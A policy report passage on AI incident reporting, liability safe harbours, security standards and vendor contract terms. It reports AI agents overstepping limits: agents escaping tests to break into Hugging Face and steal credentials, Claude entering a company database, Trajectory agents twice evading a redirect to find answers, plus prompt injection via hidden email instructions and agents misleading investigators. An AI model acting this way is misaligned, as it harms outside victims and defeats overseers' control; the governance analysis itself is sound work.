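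Some parts of a process already exist, but they are voluntary. Practice 9 of the guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA recommends notifying government, and its definition of a control incident could serve as a trigger. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of controls and to audits.

A federal process could also simplify the state rules. SB 53 allows California to accept reports made under a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own, if the federal standard is at least as strict. Developers would then file only one report for each event. This would help only with the rare incidents that meet California's definition, unless the federal process covered many more kinds of incidents.

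Criminal law does not fill the gap. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta argue that it is hard to identify such a person when an AI system acts by itself. An employee who told an agent to break into Hugging Face could face prosecution, but OpenAI's staff had told their agents to solve a test.

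### Australia and China

The Medicare portal incident showed the limits of voluntary notice in Australia. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited about a month after discovering the access to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. The notice came 84 days after the access, so OpenAI must have taken nearly two months to discover it. OpenAI later apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its own investigation first.

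Australia's data breach law would not have required an earlier message. The law applies to the organisation that holds personal information, when a breach is likely to cause someone serious harm. OpenAI did not hold the information, and neither side had evidence that OpenAI's agent had reached personal records.

China has had some reporting duties for longer than most countries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted them for general-purpose AI. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a company that finds its service producing illegal content to stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities. Since November 2025, network operators have also had to report more serious cybersecurity incidents, usually within four hours, or within one hour if critical infrastructure is involved. These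 are the shortest deadlines in the table, but they apply to whoever runs the affected network. If a Chinese developer's agent broke into a hospital, the hospital would have to report it within hours, but the developer's duty would be much less clear.

Most other countries have less in place. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

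### Duties that fall on the victim

Ordinary cybersecurity and data breach laws are much older than the AI rules and apply to far more organisations, but they usually require whoever suffered the break-in to report it. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an organisation that loses control of personal data must tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of discovering the breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for important services, requires an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller report within 72.

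These laws work reasonably well for the accountancy firm. Its assistant leaked a client's tax records, so the firm has to report the leak under Britain's version of the GDPR. If the assistant's vendor handles the data on the firm's behalf, it has to tell the firm about the leak without undue delay. Both duties apply whether or not an AI system was involved.

Data breach laws work less well when somebody else's agent breaks in. In July, Hugging Face had to consider its own legal duties before it knew whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI had no matching duty under data breach law to report the loss of Hugging Face's data, because the data had not been in OpenAI's care. OpenAI may have become responsible for protecting the stolen credentials once the agents had stored them in its files, but that is a different duty from warning the people they came from.

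The victim's deadline also starts only when the victim learns of the breach. Claude entered a company's database in the spring or early summer, and Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July. If the database held personal data about Europeans and the company had noticed nothing, its 72 hours would have started with Anthropic's message, however long those people had already been at risk, and ended on 30 July, the day Anthropic told the public.

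## What makes organisations report candidly?

Suppose the vendor of the accountancy firm's assistant drafts two reports on the leak of tax records. In the first, it explains that an outsider obtained client data through the assistant and that the vendor has fixed the problem. In the second, it adds that an engineer had warned about hidden text in March, that a manager had postponed the filter to meet a release date, and that nobody read the alert on the day of the leak. Other vendors could learn far more from the second report, but the client's lawyer could also use it to help prove that the vendor knew about the danger.

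Hoefer points out that regulators and prosecutors may also want the facts that organisations report. A company that fears these readers can send the first report, send it late or send nothing.

### The FTC's demand for incident records

On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the investigation had begun that summer. Each subpoena was more than 50 pages long, according to an unnamed source cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The FTC demanded documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies.

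The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it could compare what a company told customers about safety with what its engineers wrote after an incident. This could put a candid company at a disadvantage, because a company whose engineers wrote less would have less to hand over.

On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

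Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC and co-chairs the White House task force that had just told developers to disclose incidents immediately. Anthropic published its account of the visa applications on 9 October, and the FTC's subpoenas followed five days later. They were probably not a response to that account, since the investigation was months old and OpenAI received a subpoena too. But a lawyer at another AI company could conclude that the government wants prompt reports and may use them as evidence. The FTC has good reason to investigate, because customers need someone to act if a company has misled them.

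### How nine other industries handle reports

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim looked for lessons in the reporting systems of nine older US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They sorted the systems by seven design choices. The table applies these choices to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), through which pilots report their own mistakes, and to California's SB 53.

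| Design choice | Options | ASRS | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning or accountability | Learning | Mostly accountability |
| Who reports to whom | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies or governments | Aviation staff to NASA | Developers to a state office |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Mostly safety |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to a hazard, near miss or harm | Mostly hazards and near misses | Mostly harm |
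| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Known to the state |
| What follows | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Sharing and warnings | Yearly summary, possible legal action |

Wei and Heim found that few systems achieve both candid reporting and accountability. People will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them, but an agency that cannot fine anyone has little power to hold companies to account. Wei and Heim suggest that a country wanting both may need separate systems.

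Mandatory reporting can work if the rule is clear. Kesari's study of US states, cited by Wei and Heim, found that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% in states that required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. The requirement may have made companies more careful. Some states exempted encrypted data, so companies there did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the key. Consumer complaints about breaches were 13.1% lower in states that closed this loophole.

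Vague rules give companies more room to avoid reporting. When US carmakers had to hand over documents on safety defects, some denied that the defects concerned safety, and one later recalled cars for a defect it had said was unrelated to safety. AI developers could similarly dispute what counts as "serious harm to property" under EU rules.

Mandatory reporting rules usually cover only incidents that cause severe harm, which leaves out most of the incidents an industry could learn from. In a hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none.

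Whether reporters should be anonymous depends on who they are. Employees often fear reprisals, even when a system is anonymous. Most mandatory systems for companies record who is reporting, though the recipient may keep the name confidential.

Legal protection also seems to encourage reports. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports, though they may act differently in practice. Wei and Heim warn that companies fearing lawsuits may keep fewer records. In that case nobody, including the company, can learn from the incident.

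### Which lessons apply to security?

Wei and Heim exclude security incidents, in which an outsider compromises an AI system. Their study therefore leaves out the accountancy firm's leak, because an attacker planted the instruction. It may still cover the break-ins of 2026, where AI agents caused the harm without anyone having compromised them. This makes the study more relevant to control incidents than to prompt injection.

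The findings about clear rules, separate purposes and fear of lawsuits should apply to both, because they concern how companies and employees behave when a report could hurt them, whoever caused the incident. Kesari's evidence also comes from security breaches, though not of AI systems.

The advice to share lessons widely needs more care when the lessons come from attacks. If a pilot misreads an instrument, every other pilot can safely hear about it the same day, but the details of an attack need the same restrictions as those of an unfixed flaw. A baseline could still give people who report attacks the same protection as people who report mistakes.

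### How pilots report their own mistakes

Suppose a pilot misunderstands an instruction and climbs 1,000 feet too high, but no other aircraft is nearby. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots, could suspend her licence. She can report the mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which also accepts reports from air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers.

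The FAA lets NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run the entire Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA's staff remove details that could identify the pilot who filed a report, then look for recurring hazards and warn the industry about them. With certain exceptions, the FAA cannot use the report to take action against the pilot.

Reporting can also protect her from a penalty. If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, such as radar, it will normally waive the penalty, provided the mistake was inadvertent and she reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

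According to Wei and Heim, ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1975, or over 40,000 a year on average. They call it the gold standard for voluntary reporting and find that it has revealed hazards that no other source had.

A different body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates crashes. Its investigators need the power to examine the wreckage, flight recorders and maintenance records, because a pilot's voluntary account is not enough to explain a crash. The NTSB is separate from the FAA partly because the FAA's own rules or inspections may have contributed to a crash. It has no regulatory authority, and it lets outside experts and affected companies take part in investigations. Wei and Heim note that companies cooperate partly to get access to the information.

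US law also bars plaintiffs in a suit for damages from using the NTSB's own report, with its conclusions about the cause, but lets them use the facts that its investigators collected. An AI baseline could similarly keep a developer's frank analysis of its own mistakes out of court while leaving the times, commands and stolen files available.

### Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

Individuals usually file ASRS reports, whereas a report on an AI agent usually has to come from the company that has the logs. An engineer at OpenAI has no licence for a regulator to suspend, so the FAA's bargain would do little for her, and she would be more worried about losing her job. Protecting her is a matter for whistleblower law, which Wei and Heim don't cover.

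Removing names from reports also hides their source better in aviation, which has many thousands of pilots, than in AI, where only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Even without names, a report that an unreleased model had broken into a model-hosting platform could have come from very few of them.

A trusted operator is not enough to make companies take part. The US railway regulator copied ASRS, and NASA runs both schemes, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be keener, because these companies compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical details. Several of the FAA's other schemes also rely on trade unions, which the AI industry largely lacks.

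For AI, the closest US equivalent to NASA is probably NIST, which does not regulate developers. Hoefer notes that the federal guidance of October 2026 set up channels for sharing incidents and near misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. Developers would also want a written promise that these agencies would not pass reports to the FTC.

A private body could receive the reports instead. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned by the AI companies it covers, that would review incidents and enforce standards. Because the companies would share losses, each would have a financial reason to want the others to be honest. But a company might still hide a near miss to avoid a higher premium.

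### GovAI's seven proposals

In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (GovAI, September 2026), Zaheed Kara argues that the Hugging Face breach exposed gaps in existing rules. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

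The table lists Kara's recommendations, with a case that supports each and a likely objection.

| Recommendation | Supporting case | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission weeks before the breach | Developers would have many more reports to write |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | An unreleased prototype took part in the attack | Developers want to keep research private |
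| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | The outside inquiry at OpenAI concentrated on one week | Investigators would see trade secrets |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face did not know whose agent had attacked it | Identifying agents might also identify their users |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Anthropic found its January break-in in August | Storage is expensive, and logs contain personal data |
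| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | Aviation and healthcare, but no AI case yet | Victims may find it harder to sue |
| Require plans for repairs, check them and share the lessons | OpenAI resumed hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken over a server | Developers would lose control of their schedules |

The evidence is strongest for the first two proposals. The break-ins of 2026 happened in tests, and Kara points out that the public learned of recent incidents from researchers, AI companies, their victims and government evaluators. The proposal on safe harbours has the least evidence from the AI field, which is a good reason to begin with a pilot.

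### Who should investigate?

Developers can choose their own outside investigators, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach. This is quick, and the investigators may already know the technology, but the developer can limit what they examine. GovAI says such voluntary inquiries have produced concrete lessons, but criticises their limited scope.

A regulator could demand everything, but the company's lawyers would then check every answer. An independent board like the NTSB could have the power to demand evidence but not to punish. CSET also recommends such a body. Setting it up could take years because it would need a law, a budget and staff whom AI companies would probably try to hire.

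It would also have to develop its methods. Wei and Heim find that there is no agreed way to investigate an AI incident. An AI agent's account may also be unreliable, because training can reward a model for misleading investigators, as Matias and Zhang (2026) warn in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. Investigators should therefore give more weight to logs that the agent could not alter than to its explanation.

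The FTC's plans could make voluntary inquiries harder. Curi reports that the agency intends to send demands to third-party AI organisations. If those organisations include evaluators, a developer would have to assume that anything it told an outside investigator could reach the FTC.

### What a safe harbour should protect

A safe harbour can make it worthwhile for a company to report an incident even when discovery is unlikely. Suppose reporting the incident would cost the company £1 million in legal exposure, and hiding it would cost £5 million if it were discovered. A company that considered only money would report only if it put the chance of discovery above 20%. A safe harbour that cut the cost of reporting to £250,000 would lower that threshold to 5%. Doubling the cost of being caught to £10 million, without a safe harbour, would lower it only to 10%.

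Outsiders are very unlikely to discover a near miss, so a company may stay silent even if reporting it would do the company little harm. The ten-day rule in aviation helps here because it gives pilots a benefit for reporting as well as protection. An AI regulator could similarly promise a lower fine for a later incident if the developer had promptly reported the near misses that preceded it.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends giving developers a safe harbour from liability arising from their reports, but imposing sanctions if they misreport negligently or deliberately. Auditors approved by regulators could help detect such misreporting.

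Some people object to any special treatment for AI companies. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a government liability shield for them, saying "We cannot absolve you of responsibility", according to Pringle (2026) in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout argues that the industry's requests, including immunity from laws against collusion and an end to state rules, would free it from ordinary law.

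These objections are convincing against shielding developers from liability for the harm itself. If an agent destroys a hospital's records, the hospital should be able to claim compensation whether or not the developer reported promptly. The objections are weaker against protecting only the report, because the hospital would still have its own logs, the agent's transcript and its right to sue. The SAFE draft does not protect even the report.

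A company could abuse even a narrow safe harbour by attaching every damaging email to its report and then arguing that no court could see them. The protection should therefore cover only analysis written for the report, and documents that already existed should stay available to courts. A company should lose the protection if it reports late without good reason or leaves out something important.

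The US government has begun to ease liability for some reports. On 12 November its AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was close to expiring. In December a presidential memo gave agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports of cyber threats, with less liability for companies (Stan, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, 2026).

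It is unclear whether this protection helps an AI developer whose own agent has broken into someone else's system. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software company's website, describes the task force's advice as covering AI companies. The Reuters-based account is more likely to be right, and the organisations it lists would be reporting attacks on themselves. Protecting a bank that reports an attack does little to weaken accountability, because the bank is the victim, whereas protecting a developer could shield the party responsible.

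### More than one way to report

CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes three reporting channels. Organisations covered by law would have to report certain incidents, a voluntary channel would take reports of incidents the law doesn't cover, and anyone else could use a public channel. In the accountancy case, the assistant's vendor might have to report the leak, the firm could volunteer the 30 leaks that a filter had stopped, and the client could report a suspicious letter that quoted her tax return.

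Evidence from other industries supports this proposal fairly well. By one estimate that Wei and Heim cite, manufacturers filed 90% of the reports in a US database of problems with medical products because the law required them to. Without that requirement, the regulator might have received few of these reports. Additional reporting channels also help. Air traffic staff filed 7% of the reports in the FAA's database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, and added details to another 7% that others had already filed.

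Not everyone will use a public reporting channel. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. The accountancy firm's client would probably complain to the firm. A baseline should therefore require deployers and vendors to pass serious complaints on.

Companies could fairly object to the paperwork. For cybersecurity alone, 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. Officials who receive the reports might object to the number of trivial complaints. A single entry point would reduce both problems. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center, for example, takes reports of anything from oil spills to railway accidents and sends each to the right agency.

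A company also has a reason to be candid about an incident when someone else is reporting it. In October, Trajectory Labs gave its agents an impossible task and told them never to give up, and the agents looked for the answers on Epoch AI's website. When Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, they worked out what had happened and returned to the real one, twice. Trajectory's report described a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. In *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, Neely (2026) attributes this openness to the certainty that Epoch would publish its own account.

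That explanation is plausible, though both organisations also had reputations to build as open researchers. Google had less reason to expect a second account of Gemini's break-ins. According to Fischer and Presta, it waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

### Open models and agents in everyday use

Most proposals for mandatory reporting focus on the companies that train the largest models. Matias and Zhang, writing for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, argue that this misses a growing share of the risk. They criticise New York's RAISE Act for defining the models it covers by the money and computing power used to train them. They would instead consider how independently an AI system acts, where people use it and which tools it has.

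Their main example is a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available AI models could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to the next, and that the worm could change its strategy as it went. If a criminal released such a worm, the model's developer might not know, because the developer could not see the logs of copies running on other people's computers.

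Matias and Zhang also point to the spread of agents. By early 2026, half of the agents people had downloaded were for use in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. These figures show how many agents could cause an incident, but not how many have. The Toronto worm was also a demonstration. The evidence is enough to justify collecting reports from deployers, but it does not show that they have as many serious incidents as the leading developers.

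Small businesses and open-source developers would probably object to a test of how independently an agent acts. A threshold based on computing power is easy to check and exempts nearly all of them, whereas this test would require judgement and could cover a florist whose agent orders stock. Matias and Zhang want infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, which would partly address this objection. A baseline could also limit the duty to report to agents that enter someone else's system or expose private data.

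Suppose the accountancy firm switched to an assistant that a two-person company had built on an open-weight model. The model's developer would have no record of a leak, and the vendor might have nobody who could investigate it. The firm might be the only one that could report the leak. It could reasonably send a coordinator the logs and a one-page account, and leave the coordinator to work out which other users of the model needed a warning.

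## How could a voluntary baseline come to bind many organisations?

A voluntary standard becomes binding on companies when someone they depend on, such as a regulator, customer or insurer, makes compliance a condition of something they want.

### Citation in European law

The most formal route is through EU law. The European Commission asks one or more of Europe's recognised standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write a standard that supports a particular law. It then checks the standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry.

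From then on, a vendor that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity". Regulators presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they have evidence that it does not. The vendor may comply in some other way, but then it has to show that its product meets those requirements.

EN 18286, the first standard for the AI Act, gained this status on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It describes a quality management system, the procedures by which a company controls its own work. CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* lists cybersecurity among the subjects the standard covers, but EN 18286 is not a security standard.

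No AI security standard appears to have the status yet. The most likely candidate is CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. The two bodies put it out for comment in May 2026 and forecast publication for 12 January 2027, after which the Commission would still have to review it. The draft has separate clauses on testing for poisoned data, adversarial inputs and leaks of confidential information. It also covers acceptance criteria, which ETSI's EN 304 223 leaves open.

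Even if cited, prEN 18282 would cover only part of a baseline. It mainly covers high-risk systems, so the accountancy firm's email assistant would normally fall outside it. It also defines cybersecurity as resilience against malicious third parties. No such party is involved when an agent leaves its test environment and enters a stranger's server on its own, so a vendor could follow the standard fully without addressing control incidents.

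### Buyers, certifiers, members and insurers

The other routes are easier to see in older industries. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes several of them.

A government can impose a standard on its suppliers without regulating a whole industry. For example, a US Department of Defense contract clause requires companies that hold certain defence information to follow specified cybersecurity standards. The department enforces the clause as a customer, so a company that finds it too burdensome can give up defence work.

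Private companies can also bind one another to a standard. Card networks such as Visa include PCI DSS, the payment industry's security standard, in their rules for banks, and the banks pass the requirement on to shops. A shop has to follow the standard to take cards, whether or not the law requires it.

With certification, an assessor checks a company against the standard, and the certifying body can withdraw its approval. In FedRAMP, the US programme for cloud services, independent assessors examine a service before federal agencies may use it. If the service later falls short, the programme can suspend its authorisation. The approval is valuable because the federal government, a very large buyer, requires it.

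Membership rules depend on the other members or the organisation's board for enforcement. The reliability standards of the US electricity industry's own group, now called NERC, were long voluntary, and some companies did not fully comply. NERC asked for legal powers and received them in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the history of the grid. Like NERC, the SAFE exchange would begin with rules that only its members could enforce.

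Insurers ask about security before they sell a policy, and can contest the policy if the answers are false. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that the customer, International Control Services, had misstated its use of multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). The two sides then agreed to cancel it. An insurer could similarly ask the vendor of an AI agent for the results of a prompt injection test. But to set a price, it would need to know which results predict losses, and existing incident data are too inconsistent to show this.

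### What RAND found in older industries

Mitch and colleagues studied seven US security regimes and also drew on an eighth, FedRAMP.

| Industry | Regime | Who sets the rules | Main checks and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | CFATS | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Official review of each site's security plan, until the law lapsed in 2023 |
| Electricity | NERC standards | Industry group, with federal approval | Fines |
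| Nuclear power | Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Inspections, loss of licence |
| Contractors with classified information | NISP | Department of Defense | Loss of clearance, prosecution for deliberate leaks |
| Other defence contractors | DFARS clause | Department of Defense | Assessments, loss of contracts |
| Health care | HIPAA | Department of Health and Human Services | Audits, fines, a public list of breaches |
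| Payment cards | PCI DSS | Industry council | Network scans and assessments |
| Cloud services for government | FedRAMP | General Services Administration | Independent assessors, loss of authorisation |

Agencies led where a failure could kill people or expose government secrets, while industry bodies led where companies depended on one another. In electricity, for example, one careless company could bring down its neighbours' supply. AI has the same problem when dozens of products contain one faulty model.

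The regimes also differ in how precisely they specify what companies must do. A prescriptive rule might require a fence around every site that stores dangerous chemicals. An outcome-based rule would require the owner to keep intruders away from the chemicals, so a university could lock one laboratory instead of fencing its campus. For AI agents, a prescriptive rule might name the software that stores logs, while an outcome-based rule might require that no agent can alter its own logs. Outcome-based rules suit a wider range of companies, but someone competent has to judge each company's solution.

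Companies' own assurances proved unreliable. The Department of Defense at first let contractors declare that they met its rules. In 2019, auditors examined a sample and found contractors without multifactor authentication and with poor protection of sensitive information. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to win work. Health officials also found self-assessments unreliable when they began auditing organisations.

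Outside checks can fail too. Researchers found that some of the scanning tools for PCI DSS missed known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. At one point the health department had only 60 investigators for more than a million organisations. Mitch and colleagues point out that AI has far fewer leading developers, which would allow closer supervision. But a baseline that also covered every firm using an AI agent would again cover too many organisations to supervise closely.

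They also argue that industry-led regimes depend on powers from government. This fits NERC but not PCI DSS, for which their comparison lists no statute. Card networks can enforce PCI DSS because shops rely on them for card payments. An AI baseline could be enforced in a similar way. For example, a cloud company that sells other firms' agents through its marketplace could refuse to list any vendor that had not accepted the baseline.

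The study cannot show which regime made companies safest, because there is too little public data on their security. Its evidence is better on why companies failed to comply than on whether compliance prevented attacks.

### RAND's options for AI developers

Mitch and colleagues set out four options without choosing among them. The ratings are their own judgements.

| Option | Who would run it | Who would have to comply | Security | Burden on industry |
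|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | A new institute in the Department of Commerce | All developers of high-risk models | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | An extension of FedRAMP | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of developers | Developers that join | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary collaboration | Agencies and developers together | Nobody | Low | Low |

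The mandatory option would sort models by the computing power used to train them. Developers of the largest models would face regular audits and attacks by government testers, and all covered developers would have to report significant security incidents within 72 hours. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day, with a suggested cap of around 2% of annual revenue. A company with $1 billion in annual revenue would reach that cap after two days.

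Under the federal authorisation, an approval might last two years, and a major model update would require a new assessment. The industry consortium would publish a register of certified models and could expel developers that did not correct their faults.

Several measures in the collaborative option would also help under any of the others. Mitch and colleagues want NIST to work with industry to write technical standards for AI security. They compared 126 recommended security measures with existing standards and found gaps in the standards' coverage, including limits on how fast data can leave a system. They also suggest that NSA and CISA test AI developers' defences. One CISA exercise against a federal agency lasted eight months, far longer than a typical commercial test. However, staff shortages and developers' reluctance to open their networks could limit such help.

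They suggest that decision-makers who expect catastrophic harm choose mandatory rules, and that those who expect less severe harm choose lighter measures. But their options date from 2025 and mainly cover protecting AI models from theft, misuse and tampering. A developer could guard its model perfectly and still let an agent break into Hugging Face. The institutions would suit a wider baseline, but the requirements would also have to cover containing agents and warning outsiders.

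The federal authorisation looks like the most practical start, because it could use existing purchasing rules without waiting for Congress. Agencies could require a vendor to report control incidents at all its customers, not only at the agency that signed the contract. But a developer with no federal business could ignore the authorisation.

### Dividing the work with the AI Controls Matrix

Most enterprises buy a finished product and need to know which parts of its security are their own responsibility. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that writes security guidance for cloud services, publishes the AI Controls Matrix for this purpose. The first version listed 243 controls in 18 domains (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025).

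Version 1.1 of the AI Controls Matrix appeared in June 2026 with a questionnaire for vendors, guidance for auditors, and tables that link the controls to the EU's AI Act and NIST's documents. Virtualization Review (2026) lists the five roles it covers: model providers, application providers, cloud providers, customers, and "orchestrated service providers", which sit between the model and the application. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* explains that the matrix shows which party normally owns each control or whether several share it.

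In the accountancy case, the language model's developer is the model provider, the assistant's vendor is the application provider, and the firm is the customer. The next table shows how some of the duties in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) apply to these three parties.

| Task | Model's developer | Assistant's vendor | Accountancy firm |
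|---|---|---|---|
| Independent assessment | Has the model assessed at least once a year | Has the assistant assessed at least once a year | Reads the reports and looks for gaps that matter to its own use |
| Repairs | Fixes the model's faults and tests it again | Fixes the assistant's faults and tests it again | Tracks critical repairs and checks that they deal with its own risks |
| List of components | Lists data sources, libraries and versions | Lists the model and everything else in the product | Asks for the list when buying, and again after major updates |
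| Incidents | Keeps a tested response plan | Keeps a tested response plan | Puts incident reports and notice of changes into the contract, and plans for losing the service |
| Explaining who does what | Tells customers which controls it handles | Tells customers which controls it handles | Tells staff how to use the assistant and report problems |

AI flaws are harder to disclose because outsiders often cannot tell whose model a product contains. The list of components would have helped with this. If a model's developer announces a flaw, the firm can check its list and know at once whether it is exposed.

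Under the guidelines, customers should also keep an inventory of their AI services, including tools that employees bought without asking. Otherwise a vendor's warning might go to one employee's private account, and the firm's security staff would never see it.

For independent assessments, the customer mainly has to read the provider's report. This is realistic for a small firm, but the report may not cover how the firm has set up the product. For example, the assessor may have tested the assistant before the firm connected it to client files. ETSI is stricter, because it requires the organisation operating a system to test it before use. A reasonable compromise would be for the vendor to supply a short test kit, with perhaps 50 emails containing test attacks that the firm could send to its own trial account in an afternoon.

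Using the matrix is voluntary. According to CybersecTools' *Cloud Security Alliance AI Controls Matrix*, a vendor can submit its questionnaire answers to a public registry and obtain a first-level certification. Those answers are a self-assessment, and the Department of Defense's experience is a good reason not to rely on them alone. A customer can make the answers enforceable by attaching them to the contract as promises.

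### Contract terms for an AI agent

Suppose the accountancy firm wants to replace its assistant with an agent that reads email, prepares tax returns and pays suppliers. It could ask the vendor for the terms below. The figures are illustrative.

| Term | What the vendor promises |
|---|---|
| Test evidence | Results for the exact version on sale, with the attacks tried, the number of attempts and the success rate, plus a yearly independent assessment |
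| Flaw reports | A channel for reports, a reply from a person within three working days, and permission for the firm to attack its own trial account |
| Notice of changes | 30 days' warning, with new test results, before it changes the model or adds a tool. For urgent security fixes, notice on the same day |
| Notice of incidents | A first warning within 24 hours of having good reason to suspect that the agent has exposed the firm's data or entered someone else's system |
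| Logs | Transcripts and tool calls for 12 months, records of payments and permissions for longer, and a way for the firm to export both |
| Cooperation | The relevant logs within two days of a request, a named investigator, and a written account of the cause within 30 days |
| Remedies | The firm can switch the agent off without paying for the lost time, and can end the contract after a serious breach |

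Suppose the model's developer plans to release a new version in March. The vendor tests it and finds that instructions hidden in emails now succeed in 3% of attempts, up from 0.5%. Under the contract, the vendor has to tell the firm before switching. The firm can then ask to stay on the old version, or remove the agent's access to the bank account until the vendor has a better filter. Without that term, the firm might not find out about the change until a payment went missing.

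If a fraudulent email later tricks the agent into paying a thief, the firm can start tracing the payment within two days of asking for the logs. The vendor has to find out whether its other customers received the same email.

The vendor can keep these promises only if the developer makes matching ones. If the developer deletes its records after 30 days, the vendor cannot produce them in the third month. The vendor should therefore settle its terms with the developer before it signs with the firm.

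The firm would also have to limit the agent's access, keep its own email and bank records, and promptly report odd behaviour. If it gave the agent unlimited spending power against the vendor's advice, it could hardly blame the vendor for the whole loss.

If the agent enters a supplier's server, the supplier usually cannot enforce the 24-hour warning because it did not sign the contract. English law lets the parties give an outsider that right, so the firm and the vendor could agree that any organisation whose system the agent enters may demand a warning and the relevant logs. Vendors would probably resist because they could not know in advance how many outsiders might make demands.

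A 20-person accounting firm also has little bargaining power against a large vendor. Its professional body could publish standard terms for all accountants, and a bank or government department could negotiate terms that the vendor then offers to everyone. Vendors would benefit too, because a vendor with 500 customers who each send their own 100 questions has to write 50,000 answers. With a common questionnaire, it would write only 100, plus a few for unusual cases.

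### Box-ticking and rules that age

One security expert told Mitch and colleagues that organisations under rigid rules may treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume they are secure once they finish. An AI vendor could choose the easiest attacks, run the required number and file the result.

The defence audits suggest that skipping basic requirements can be a bigger problem than complying with them mechanically. Some contractors lacked multifactor authentication, which any checklist would include. Simple requirements are useful for such basics, provided that somebody independent checks them. For harder matters, such as whether an agent stays within its limits, the baseline should specify the outcome and let the tester choose new attacks each time.

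Standards can also go out of date or arrive late. An independent review found that officials had not updated the cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. The Council of the EU (2026) named the "delayed preparation of standards" as a problem for the AI Act's high-risk rules, which the EU then postponed.

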